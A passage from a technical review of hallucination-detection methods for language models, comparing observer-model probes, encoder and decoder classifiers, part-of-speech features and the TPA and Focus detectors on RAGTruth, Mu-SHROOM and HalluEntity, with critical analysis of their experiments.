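A weighted average of the two detectors' scores performed 0.060 better than LettuceDetect alone (95% interval 0.050 to 0.070) and 0.030 better than the probe alone. Under the formula for combining two scores, this gain corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35 between the scores, so the detectors often make different mistakes. Rathmayr and colleagues chose the weights on the test data, but equal weights would have lowered AUROC by only 0.0004 and F1 by only 0.016.

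### Pooling, layers and overfitting

Rathmayr and colleagues chose the tokens and the layer by cross-validation on 5,000 training responses. The table gives AUROC for the smallest and largest observers.

| Activations | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the response, best layer | 0.733 | 0.803 |
| Average over the response, last layer | 0.668 | 0.736 |
| Second-last token of the response | 0.632 | 0.703 |
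| Last token before the response | 0.524 | 0.522 |

O'Neill and colleagues had good results from the final token alone, but they were judging one sentence. A RAGTruth response can contain an error many sentences before its end, and an average over the response includes the activations at that point. The best layer was slightly above the middle of each observer, although the search covered only the upper half.

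The score at the token before the response is suspiciously low. That token's activation can reveal the task type, which alone gives an AUROC of about 0.68 on the whole corpus. The score may be low because the 5,000 responses came mostly from one task. If so, the comparison of layers and tokens may not apply equally to the other two tasks.

Overfitting was again a serious problem. With the default penalty and no compression, the 14B probe had an AUROC of 0.9995 on its training data but only 0.801 on the test data. Compression raised the test score to 0.894. A stronger penalty without compression worked slightly better, giving test scores of 0.886 to 0.900 across the four observers.

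A small set of labels for the right kind of error was also more useful than a much larger set for another kind. Rathmayr and colleagues trained other probes on at least 100,000 question-answering examples without source documents, and these scored only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth. They differed in several other ways, including compression, but still scored at least 0.08 lower than uncompressed probes trained on RAGTruth.

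### Can the observer just say whether it sees an error?

Rathmayr and colleagues also asked each observer directly whether any part of the response was unsupported. They used the probability of "Yes" as the score. This gave AUROCs from 0.418 to 0.728, each at least 0.166 below that of the probe on the same model. They conclude that the activations contain information missing from the verdict.

This comparison is uneven because the probe was trained on 15,090 labelled responses, while the prompted model was not trained on any. Rathmayr and colleagues tried only one prompt, and the below-chance result for Llama suggests that it worked poorly for some models. Training the observer to answer the question, or training a classifier on all its output logits, would be a fairer test of whether the information is missing from the output.

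### New generators and the cost of losing the original one

The same 14B probe worked on all six RAGTruth generators, with AUROCs from 0.811 on GPT-4's responses to 0.916 on Llama-2-13B's. It had been trained on responses from all six, so Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes that each left out one generator. In the strictest version, which also kept the test prompts out of training, the average AUROC fell by 0.003. They estimated that leaving out a generator could lower AUROC by about 0.02. But all six generators date from 2023, and newer ones may make different errors.

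The probe's threshold transferred less well than its ranking. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 hallucinated in only about 10% of their responses, and the probe's F1 on the two models' responses was about 0.40.

No experiment in *Grounding Probes* compares an observer with the generator's own activations or adds an observer to the generator's logits, but a rough comparison is possible for Llama-2-7B. Dubanowska and colleagues' logistic regression on Llama-2-7B's activations had an AUROC of 0.795 across the three tasks, while the 14B observer probe reached 0.842 on the same model's responses. This suggests that detecting unsupported statements doesn't require access to the generator. It doesn't show that an outside reader is inherently better, because the observer is a newer and larger model and Rathmayr and colleagues controlled overfitting carefully.

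LUMINA, which measures how much a response draws on the source and how much on the model's own knowledge, has a published average of 0.857 on GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The observer probe averaged 0.818 on the same two models, and 0.865 when combined with LettuceDetect.

*CORTEX* (2026) compares a model's activations for the same response tokens with and without the source, which can show more directly what the source changes. On RAGTruth, it detected hallucinated tokens better than SAPLMA and a sparse-feature detector, which both use only the version with the source.

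### An observer with web search

Mu-SHROOM answers come without a source document, so an observer model has to rely on what it learned in training or on search results. Chandler, Abburi and colleagues (2025) used both in *Deloitte (Drocks) at SemEval-2025 Task 3*. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into claims and wrote a search query for each one. The observer, a Llama 3.2 model with 1 or 3 billion parameters, then read the search results, the question and the answer.

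For each token, the larger observer produced 172,089 numbers from all 28 layers: attention outputs, residual-stream activations and the scaling factors used in normalisation. A two-layer network, trained on only 507 labelled answers, used these numbers to classify that token alone. The system came first of 33 teams in French, with an IoU of 0.647, and in the top ten in all 14 languages except Chinese, where it came 13th.

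The published results use whichever observer did better on each language's test data, so they slightly overstate performance. In French, the smaller observer had an IoU of only 0.57.

Chandler and colleagues also tested the 3-billion-parameter version without web search. It had about as much labelled data as Aryal and Akomoize's logit detector and, like that detector, judged each token separately. The table compares the two detectors' correlations with the annotators' judgments.

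| Language | Howard system, logits | Deloitte system, no search | Deloitte system, with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.399 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Finnish | 0.343 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Catalan | 0.375 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| English | 0.275 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Swedish | 0.067 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The observer's activations were much more useful than the logits of the chosen tokens, even without outside information. But those logits are a weak baseline because they aren't enough to calculate the tokens' probabilities. The two systems also used different classifiers. A detector with the generator's full distributions might have performed closer to the one using the observer's activations.

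Search made a smaller difference. It raised IoU in 12 of the 14 languages, but the overall average rose only from 0.52 to 0.54. In Chinese, search reduced the correlation from 0.51 to 0.30. Most of the system's performance therefore comes from the observer's existing knowledge or from patterns in how hallucinated answers look.

### Why one encoder's low score settles little

Tufa, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *FiRC-NLP at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had much less success when they fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual bidirectional encoder, to label tokens. They compared it with three ways of prompting GPT-4o-mini, an autoregressive model. The table shows IoU multiplied by 100.

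| Detector | Information supplied | English | French | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R, fine-tuned | Answer only | 4.06 | 33.06 | 43.81 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Question and answer | 38.77 | 40.94 | 27.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The same, plus its own answer | 49.15 | 55.06 | 42.09 |
| GPT-4o-mini | The same as the second row, plus a reference from web search | 49.24 | 60.88 | 41.41 |

The gap in English between 4.06 and 49.24 doesn't show the effect of the autoregressive architecture alone, because XLM-R received neither the reference nor the question. No encoder can tell from only "It is Columbia" whether the answer is right. GPT-4o-mini is also a far more capable model, and it needed no fine-tuning on the small multilingual training set. In Chinese, XLM-R had the highest IoU of the four methods, although two of the prompting methods had higher correlations.

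Another team did much better with the same family of encoders. Hailemariam et al. (2025) report in *LCTeam at SemEval-2025 Task 3* that their fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa came second in Chinese and in the top ten in seven other languages. Tufa and colleagues' low scores must be due in large part to their training setup, which they acknowledge was relatively simple.

Outside Mu-SHROOM, training data can also matter more than architecture. In *ToolHACE*, Ivanov, Pletenev and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on answers that models wrote after calling tools such as search engines and databases. Detectors trained only on other kinds of hallucination did poorly, and training on tool-based answers closed much of the gap. *Fast and Faithful* (2026) reports that training sets in which nearly every answer is hallucinated can make a detector flag too many answers as hallucinated. Comparing encoders therefore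 requires giving each model the same labelled examples with the same information.

### Causal and bidirectional encoders on RAGTruth

RAGTruth allows a better comparison because several groups have fine-tuned models on its training data and given them the source, question and response. The table shows F1, in points, for whole responses.

| Detector | Direction | Parameters | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
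| LettuceDetect, base | Bidirectional | 150 million | 76.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, fine-tuned | Causal | 13 billion | 78.7 |
| LettuceDetect, large | Bidirectional | 396 million | 79.2 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, fine-tuned | Causal | 2 billion | 81.8 |
| RAG-HAT, based on Llama-3-8B | Causal | 8 billion | 83.9 |

The large LettuceDetect matched a causal model about 30 times its size. It also had a higher F1 on spans, 58.9 against 52.7, but Kovács and Recski wrote their own scoring program for spans because the original was not public. On whole responses, two causal models scored higher than LettuceDetect, the older RAG-HAT and the newer Qwen3.5-2B. These results don't consistently favour causal or bidirectional models, and the models also differ in age, size and training method.

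The Qwen result comes from the most nearly controlled comparison. Kovács, He and colleagues (*Beyond Document Grounding*, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B and mmBERT-base, a bidirectional encoder with 307 million parameters, on the same 145,250 examples of text, code and tool output. Rathmayr and colleagues note that the trained mmBERT-base scores below the older LettuceDetect on RAGTruth, and so also below Qwen.

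Qwen's ability to process longer inputs is unlikely to explain its advantage here, because the longest RAGTruth input has 2,632 tokens and mmBERT was trained with up to 8,192. The advantage could instead come from differences in size, pre-training or output. Qwen has more than six times as many parameters, and it writes out the unsupported passages and their categories, while mmBERT labels each token.

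Other LettuceDetect successors mostly replace one bidirectional encoder with another. *Turk-LettuceDetect* (2025) compares three such encoders on a Turkish version of RAGTruth, and *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) adds mmBERT for Danish and Icelandic.

A cleaner experiment would use the paired Ettin models, which *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) introduced to compare the two designs. Each pair has a bidirectional encoder and a causal decoder with the same size and training recipe, and the pairs range from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The encoders did better at classification and retrieval, and the decoders at generating text. That suggests a bidirectional model might be the better token classifier at equal size, but detecting hallucinations requires comparing a response with its source, which classifying ordinary text may not.

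LettuceDetect already has versions based on the Ettin encoders. Fine-tuning the matching decoders on RAGTruth, with the same token classifier and input order, would remove differences in size, data and output. It would not completely isolate the effect of reading direction, because the encoders learn by filling in hidden words and the decoders by predicting the next one.

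## Do part-of-speech tags help a detector?

Part-of-speech tags require the least compute of the three inputs, because a tagger needs only the finished text and is far smaller than an observer model. But a tag contains no information about facts. For example, "1931" and "1932" are both tagged as numerals, regardless of which year a bridge opened. Tags can help only indirectly, either because some word classes contain more errors than others or because a signal such as low probability means something different on a date than on "the".

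### Error rates by word class

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, measured error rates in 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. An earlier project, FActScore, had split the biographies into short statements and checked them against Wikipedia. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-4o to turn those verdicts into labels for 18,785 short units of text, then checked and corrected the labels. They call the units entities, although the units include words such as "he" and "on" as well as "Ramos Mejia" and "March 9, 1941". About 15% of the units in the dataset, HalluEntity, are hallucinated.

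The researchers also ran a tagger over every word. The table shows five word classes.

| Word class | Share of all words | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| Numerals | 4.4% | 36.2% |
| Nouns | 17.5% | 33.6% |
| Proper nouns | 18.3% | 30.9% |
| Adjectives | 7.1% | 28.9% |
| Adpositions, such as "in" and "of" | 15.1% | 11.7% |

The odds that a numeral is hallucinated are 0.57 (0.362/0.638), about 4.3 times the odds for an adposition (0.13).

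Word class alone makes a weak detector. If a program scores each word by the error rate of its class, the figures in the table imply an AUROC of 0.61 among words in these five classes. The AUROC is low because nearly two-thirds of numerals are correct and four of the five classes have similar error rates.

This information would help even less when added to a logit score. If the logit score has an AUROC of 0.70 and the tag score has one of 0.61, the formula for combining two scores gives 0.72 when they are uncorrelated. But generators' predictions are usually less certain for names and numbers than for prepositions, so the two scores are probably correlated. With a correlation of 0.3, the combined AUROC is only 0.705. If tags improve a good detector by more than a point or two, something other than these error rates is probably responsible.

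### Position, names and labelling rules

Some of the difference between word classes may come from where the words occur in a sentence. Yeh and colleagues found that 9% of the first six words in a sentence were hallucinated, compared with 25% of the words in the middle and 36% of the last six. Sentences in a biography often begin with "He was" and end with a date or a place.

Position cannot be the whole explanation, though, because that would require an implausible arrangement of words. If position alone determined the error rate, nearly all numerals would have to be among the last six words of their sentences to reach 36%, and more than four-fifths of adpositions would have to be among the first six to be as low as 11.7%.

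Proper nouns vary in how likely they are to be hallucinated. Only 13.4% of the words in people's names were hallucinated, probably because the prompt gave the name of the person to write about. For other kinds of named entity, such as places and dates, the rate was often above 30%. The name from the prompt and an invented birthplace get the same part-of-speech tag, so a detector may also need information about the type of entity or whether the name appeared in the prompt.

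The labelling rules matter more. HalluEntity's instructions to GPT-4o were to label neutral words such as "he", "in" and "on" as correct. If a biography gives the wrong birthplace in "born in Ramos Mejia", only "Ramos Mejia" counts as hallucinated. An adposition normally counts as an error only if it is part of a longer unit. These rules therefore partly explain both the low rate for adpositions and the ratio of 4.3.

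*Detecting Hallucinated Content in Conditional Neural Sequence Generation* (Zhou, Neubig and colleagues, 2020) used different annotation rules from HalluEntity. It studied older systems that translated Chinese into English or summarised BBC articles in one sentence. Its translation guidelines give the example "John likes Mary, but Mary does not like John", which a system might render as "John likes Mary, and Mary likes John". Annotators had to mark "and" and the second "likes", because changing those words would correct the sentence. In HalluEntity, "and" is a neutral word.

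Despite these differences, Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern. Nouns made up the largest share of the hallucinated words in both tasks. Nouns also had the highest error rate in the translations, while cardinal numbers had the highest in the summaries. These results are mainly of historical interest because the systems were far weaker than current language models. Between 38% and 53% of the words in their summaries were hallucinated.

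The researchers also suggest that simple word matching worked well on the summaries because most hallucinated words were nouns. A program that flagged every word missing from the article had an F1 of 0.54 to 0.57. But flagging every word in the summaries would have scored higher for three of the four summarisation systems, and as high as 0.69 for one. So the matching result is poor evidence that word classes make errors easy to find.

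Sometimes the definition of an error depends partly on word class. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation*, Rebuffel, Roberti and colleagues (2021) wanted to train a system on Wikipedia sentences and their accompanying tables, but many of the sentences contain facts missing from the tables. Their program labels the words automatically by dividing each sentence into statements and scoring only the names, adjectives and numbers by comparing them with the table. It then averages the scores within each statement and gives every word in that statement the same label.

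In one of their examples, a sentence gives a birth date for the cyclist Kian Emadi, but his table contains none. The program marks both the date and "born" as unsupported. On labels like these, a detector with part-of-speech tags could do well by learning the labelling rule. Prepositions would also appear to have a much higher error rate than in HalluEntity, because they get the same label as the statement they belong to. Error rates by word class are therefore comparable only between datasets with the same annotation rules.

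### How a tag changes the meaning of another signal

Suppose a generator gives the word "in" a probability of 0.3 and a year 0.9 in one answer, but gives "in" 0.9 and the year 0.3 in another. The two probabilities average 0.6 in both answers, so a detector that uses only the average cannot distinguish them.

The second answer is more worrying. A probability of 0.3 on "in" may only mean that the sentence could have continued with "during" or "on", but the same probability on a year suggests that the generator spread its probability across several dates. Averaging the probabilities separately for adpositions and numerals would reveal the difference.

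A simple classifier for individual words can make the same distinction:

$$\text{log-odds of hallucination} = a_{\text{tag}} + b_{\text{tag}} \times \text{signal}$$

The term $a_{\text{tag}}$ depends on how often words with that tag are wrong, and $b_{\text{tag}}$ controls how strongly the signal counts for them. If the signal is the negative log-probability, $b$ could be close to zero for adpositions and large for numerals. Without tags, the classifier has to use the same $a$ and $b$ for every word.

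Part-of-speech tags can help a detector interpret other signals, even when the tags are weak evidence by themselves. Lu and colleagues argue this about signals from the feed-forward networks, which store much of what a model learned in training. Heavy reliance on those networks is normal when the model generates "the" or "of", but it may signal a hallucination when the model generates a name that should have come from the supplied document.

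### Focus and its keyword filter

An early detector based on this idea is Focus, which Zhang, Qiu and colleagues introduced in 2023. Yeh and colleagues describe its score for token $i$ as

$$y_i = k_i \times (h_i + 0.9\,p_i)$$

Here $k_i$ is 1 for keywords and 0 for everything else. A program selects the keywords by part of speech and entity type. The term $h_i$ measures uncertainty by combining the token's negative log-probability with the entropy, after an adjustment that gives rare words more weight. The term $p_i$ carries forward an average of earlier tokens' scores, weighted by token $i$'s attention to each.

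Suppose "in" has an uncertainty of 4 and the year after it has an uncertainty of 2. A detector without the filter would rank "in" as more suspicious than the year, but Focus gives "in" a score of 0. If the year divides its attention equally between "in" and an earlier keyword with a score of 3, then $p$ is 1.5 and the year scores 2 + 0.9 × 1.5 = 3.35.

Yeh and colleagues tested Focus on HalluEntity with Llama-3-8B. The table compares Focus with two simple scores and with SAR, which weights each token by how much removing it changes the sentence's meaning. AUPRC is another name for PR-AUC.

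| Method | AUROC | AUPRC | Best possible F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Log-probability | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Entropy | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Focus also came first with each of the 16 other models in the experiment. Its AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.79, compared with 0.54 to 0.62 for log-probability. All of these models scored text that ChatGPT had written, so the weak results for log-probability and entropy don't show how well ChatGPT's own probabilities would have worked.

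The results also don't show how much the tags contributed, because Focus differs from plain log-probability in its filter, its adjustment for rare words, its use of entropy and its propagation of earlier scores. The filter also has an advantage on this dataset because it gives function words a score of 0, and most of them counted as correct under the labelling instructions.

A filter can produce a respectable AUROC even when the scores behind it are worthless. Suppose the keywords include 80% of the hallucinated units and 40% of the correct ones, and that a program gives keywords random scores and everything else zero. Its AUROC would be

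$$\frac{1 + 0.8 - 0.4}{2} = 0.70$$

Focus's errors suggest that much of its performance came from its keyword filter. On proper nouns, nouns and numerals, it missed fewer hallucinations than log-probability but raised more false alarms. It often flagged correct names, including "American" and the film title "A Bronx Tale". On verbs, auxiliaries and adverbs, it raised fewer false alarms than log-probability but missed more hallucinations. A keyword filter is least likely to find a mistake in a verb, such as a biography's claim that someone founded a company he had only joined.

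SAR is designed to find the important words without a tagger, but it misses many wrong names. Deleting "Santa" or "Cruz" from a sentence about Santa Cruz hardly changes the meaning, because the other word remains, so SAR gives both words a low weight. Part-of-speech tags avoid this problem because they mark both words as proper nouns, however much their meanings overlap.

The propagation step may be as valuable as the filter. Log-probability missed more errors towards the ends of sentences, where most errors occurred, while Focus missed fewer there. That is useful if, as Snel and Oh found, only the first token of a hallucinated span tends to look uncertain. The tag alone would not help with the later tokens in an invented name, because they have a high probability and the same tag as the first.

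### Seven sources of a token's probability

TPA, the detector that Lu and colleagues built, keeps tokens from every part of speech. It estimates how much each component of the generator contributed to each token's probability, then averages these contributions by part of speech.

After each block, TPA uses the logit lens to read off the probability of the token that the generator eventually wrote. The change in probability is the block's contribution. If a year has a probability of 0.10 before a feed-forward network and 0.25 after it, the network contributed 0.15. Because each block starts where the previous one stopped, the contributions add up exactly to the final probability:

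$$P = \Delta P_{\text{embedding}} + \sum_{l}\left(\Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{attention}} + \Delta P^{(l)}_{\text{feed-forward}}\right) + \Delta P_{\text{normalisation}}$$

TPA then divides the attention term into four parts, for attention to the question, the supplied document, earlier tokens in the response and the most recent token. The embedding, the feed-forward networks and the final normalisation bring the total to seven sources.

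The total is exact, but the way TPA divides the attention term is partly a convention. TPA first splits a layer's attention contribution among its heads, in proportion to the exponential of each head's direct effect on the token's logit. If a layer has two heads, and one raises the logit by 1 while the other lowers it by 1, their shares are 88% and 12%. The head that lowered the logit therefore gets 12% of the credit when the layer as a whole raises the token's probability. Within each head, TPA divides the credit in proportion to attention weights, which show where the head took information from but not how that information affected the token's probability.

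TPA's normalisation term compares the token's probability before and after rescaling, so it depends on the length of the last state, which the logits don't contain. Removing this term lowered F1 by 5.8% on Llama-3-8B, more than removing the part-of-speech tags did.

### Five tokens with tags

Suppose the response is "Renovation ended in 1931" and the tokeniser splits "Renovation" into two pieces, which both count as nouns. The contributions in this table are invented for illustration.

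| Token | Tag | Question | Document | Earlier response | Most recent token | Feed-forward | Normalisation | Embedding | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renov | Noun | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| ation | Noun | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| ended | Verb | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| in | Adposition | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
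| 1931 | Numeral | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.80 |

The document's contribution averages 0.164 across all five tokens. By tag, it averages 0.225 for nouns, 0.05 for verbs, 0.30 for adpositions and 0.02 for numerals. The low numeral score means the year came almost entirely from the model's own knowledge, which is suspicious if the document was supposed to supply it.

If we exchange the document and feed-forward values of "in" and "1931", the document contributes 0.30 to the year and 0.02 to "in", so the year looks well supported. The average document contribution is still 0.164, the average feed-forward contribution is still 0.21, and the standard deviations are unchanged, so only the averages by tag distinguish the two responses.

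TPA uses 18 tags, so it produces 18 × 7 = 126 numbers for each response, with zeros for any tag that does not occur. It passes these numbers to five classifiers built with XGBoost, a gradient-boosting program. Each classifier is trained on a different part of the training data, and the five vote on the result.

### The gain over plain averages

Lu and colleagues compared TPA with two versions that don't use the tags. One uses each source's average contribution over the whole response, which gives seven features. The other adds the standard deviation of each source's contribution, for a total of 14 features. The table gives F1 in points.

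| Dataset and generator | Averages | With standard deviations | Averages by tag | Gain over averages | Gain over both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 70.6 | 71.6 | 72.4 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 75.1 | 76.5 | 79.8 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| RAGTruth, Llama 3 8B | 74.6 | 75.4 | 78.4 | 3.9 | 3.0 |
| RAGTruth, Mistral 7B | 84.9 | 85.2 | 87.0 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Dolly, Llama 2 7B | 67.7 | 72.1 | 75.3 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
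| Dolly, Llama 2 13B | 58.3 | 60.1 | 80.8 | 22.5 | 20.7 |
| Dolly, Llama 3 8B | 59.5 | 58.7 | 75.3 | 15.8 | 16.6 |

The version with tags did better in all seven cases. On RAGTruth, it led the plain averages by 1.8 to 4.6 points, but standard deviations alone accounted for 15% to 58% of that lead, leaving a gain of 0.8 to 3.3 points.

Gains of this size are close to the sampling error. RAGTruth has 450 test responses for each of its original generators. If two detectors disagree on 90 of them, the difference between their accuracies has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and F1 varies by a similar amount. The gain of 0.8 points for Llama 2 7B could easily be chance. The gain of 3.3 points for the 13B model is more convincing but not decisive. Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments with five random seeds, but this measures only the variation from training, not the variation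 from which responses are in the test set.

Much of the large gain on Dolly came from replacing a detector that had failed. Dolly has only 100 responses per generator, and the published recall figures imply that 58, 55 and 41 of them contain hallucinations. Flagging every response would therefore give an F1 of 0.73, 0.71 and 0.58. With both Llama 2 models, the plain averages did worse than that. On Llama 2 7B, the version with tags was only 2 points better than flagging everything.

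The comparison also doesn't measure how much tags would add to a detector that uses only the logits, because all three versions use contributions from inside the generator. Adding up the seven contributions for one tag gives the average probability of the tokens with that tag, so TPA also contains an output-level signal. A detector that used only those 18 averages wouldn't need access to the inner layers. Comparing it with one that used a single average over all tokens would test directly whether the tags help.

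### Is it the word classes or the extra features?

The version with tags has nine times as many features as the version with standard deviations. Extra features can cause overfitting, which would make the tags look worse than they are. But extra features can also preserve useful details unrelated to grammar. For example, dividing a response into 18 groups by position would keep far more information than averaging over the whole text, and Yeh and colleagues found that position is strongly related to error rates.

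The tags may also reveal which task a response comes from. RAGTruth's business descriptions contain the most errors, and they probably have a different mix of word classes from news summaries. TPA gives absent tags a value of zero, so its features partly record which classes occur in the response. TPA had an AUROC of 0.787 on Llama 2 7B and 0.868 on the 13B model. Flagging every business description gives 0.712 and 0.809 on the same data, about 0.06 to 0.08 lower.

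Four controls would separate these explanations:

| Control | Features | What a high score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the tags among the tokens of each response | 126 | The extra features or the mix of tags help, not the match between tag and token |
| Use 18 segments of the response in place of tags | 126 | Position works as well as grammar |
| Use only the number of tokens with each tag | 18 | The detector recognises the task or the style |
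| Use two groups, function words and all others | 14 | A fine division into word classes is unnecessary |

Shuffling the tags is the most informative of these. In the example above, it might give "in" the numeral tag and "1931" the adposition tag, but the response would still contain two nouns, a verb, an adposition and a numeral, and the number of features would stay the same. If F1 fell back to the level of the plain averages, the gain must have come from having the right tag on each token. The two-group control has as many features as the version with standard deviations, so comparing the two would control for the number of features.

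Researchers should also score each RAGTruth task separately, to rule out a gain that comes only from recognising the task.

### Numerals change sign

Lu and colleagues used SHAP, which estimates how much each feature raised or lowered a classifier's prediction. With Llama 2 7B, a large normalisation contribution to numerals was one of the strongest signs of a hallucination, but with Llama 2 13B it was a sign of a correct response.

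They suggest that the larger model uses normalisation differently. That is possible, but the classifier could also cause the reversal. Many of the 126 features are correlated, and decision trees may rely on one feature in one dataset and use it to correct for another feature in the next. If numerals are more common in some tasks, the sign could reflect which task had more errors. SHAP explains the classifier's predictions, but it cannot identify why the feature is associated with hallucinations.

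Whatever the cause, a fixed rule about numerals would fail on one of the two models. Anyone who uses TPA with a new generator should retrain the detector on labelled responses from that generator.

The most useful word class also varied by model. The document's contribution to nouns was the top feature for the Llama 2 models and Mistral, but for Llama 3 it was the contribution to adpositions, which had the lowest error rate of the five classes in HalluEntity. A wrong preposition can reverse a relationship, as in "flights from Paris" and "flights to Paris", and a preposition may also reflect how closely the generator followed the document's wording. The Llama 3 result is another reason not to choose tags by their error rates or filter out function words.

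TPA is slow because it calculates the seven contributions, not because it uses tags. On an A100 GPU, it took about 20 seconds to process one response, or roughly 17 hours for each dataset and generator. Rathmayr and colleagues' largest observer probe took 0.2 seconds on the same type of GPU. Lu and colleagues processed the tokens one at a time to save memory. A parallel version should be much faster, but it would still need a calculation over the whole vocabulary after every block. Averaging token probabilities by tag would take almost no extra computation if the probabilities were already available.

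### Are the tags already in the activations?

A detector that has inner-layer activations may gain little from tags, because a probe can usually recover a word's part of speech from its activation. Few words can be more than one part of speech, as Hewitt and colleagues pointed out, so a vector that identifies the token nearly always identifies its part of speech. The generator also needs grammatical information to choose the next word.

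The exceptions are words whose class depends on what comes next. In "the light faded", "light" is a noun, and in "the light rain stopped" it is an adjective. A causal model's activation at "light" is the same in both sentences because the preceding text is identical, whereas a tagger that reads the finished text can distinguish the two uses. Such cases are probably too rare to matter much for hallucination detection.

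Tags could still make the information easier to use. Suppose one entry of the activation is 1 for numerals and 0 for other words, and another entry measures uncertainty. A linear probe adds the two entries with fixed weights, so it cannot learn that uncertainty matters only on numerals, which would require multiplying them. Averaging the activations over the response also removes information, because the average contains the share of numerals and the overall uncertainty but not whether the numerals were the uncertain words.

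A small neural network applied to each token before averaging can learn the multiplication. Tags should therefore help a linear probe on averaged activations more than they help a nonlinear detector or one that works token by token. The TPA results don't test this, because TPA reduces each token to seven numbers instead of using the activations.

It would be better to train one probe on individual tokens and average its scores by tag than to average the activations themselves by tag. With 18 tags, averaging the scores gives the detector only 18 inputs. Averaging the activations would give it 73,728, because each activation has 4,096 numbers, and probes with far fewer inputs have already overfitted badly on RAGTruth. The ablation procedure described earlier would then show whether the 18 average scores work better than a single average.

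Tags might also remove the need for a second language model. Luo and colleagues used GPT-4o to find the exact answer tokens, where the truthfulness signal is strongest. In replies to short factual questions, those tokens are usually names, nouns or numbers, so a detector could restrict the average to these word classes instead. This would be less precise than using GPT-4o.

### Semantic roles and other languages

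Semantic role labelling, a related method, divides text by meaning instead of word class. It identifies the action in a sentence, who performed it, what it affected, and when and where it happened. In "Petra van Staveren won a silver medal at the 2008 Olympics", the action is "won", the performer is "Petra van Staveren", the object is "a silver medal" and the occasion is "at the 2008 Olympics". Each part is a claim that a detector can check separately, whereas a part-of-speech tag covers only one word.

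Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir (2025), in *Hallucination Detectives at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, used these roles to find hallucinated spans in Mu-SHROOM's English and Arabic answers. They asked GPT-4 for background information on each question. A second model then estimated whether this information supported each part of the answer. They combined that estimate with a confidence score from the supplied logits and flagged every part whose combined score was below 0.5.

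The confidence score does not measure confidence, at least as published. For a part with $n$ tokens, it is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. If the lower sum runs over the same $n$ tokens, the fractions always add up to 1 and the score is always $1/n$, whatever the logits are. Both published examples fit this. "A silver medal" has three tokens and a score of 0.333, and "in the 2008 Summer Olympics in Beijing, China" has nine tokens, counting the comma, and a score of 0.111. The system therefore favours short parts over long ones and makes no use of the generator's uncertainty.

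In English, Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir's system had an intersection-over-union of 0.358, barely above the 0.349 from marking every character as hallucinated. Its correlation of 0.322 was higher than the 0.275 of Aryal and Akomoize's logit detector, but it also had background information from GPT-4. Elchafei and Abu-Elkheir report no version that divides the answer more simply, for example into phrases of equal length, so the benefit of semantic roles is unknown.

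Their Arabic results show how much such methods depend on the quality of the language tools. A general multilingual role labeller gave an intersection-over-union of 0.205 and a correlation of 0.159. A parser designed for Arabic, followed by a program that extracts the roles, raised these to 0.28 and 0.21.

Part-of-speech features would face the same problem. Lu and colleagues used an English tagger and left other languages to future work. Arabic often attaches prepositions and the definite article to the following noun, so one written word can contain three word classes. TPA copies one tag to all the pieces of a word, so it would put the preposition and the noun in the same group. An Arabic version would have to split such words before tagging and then match the parts to the generator's tokens, which may divide the word at different places.
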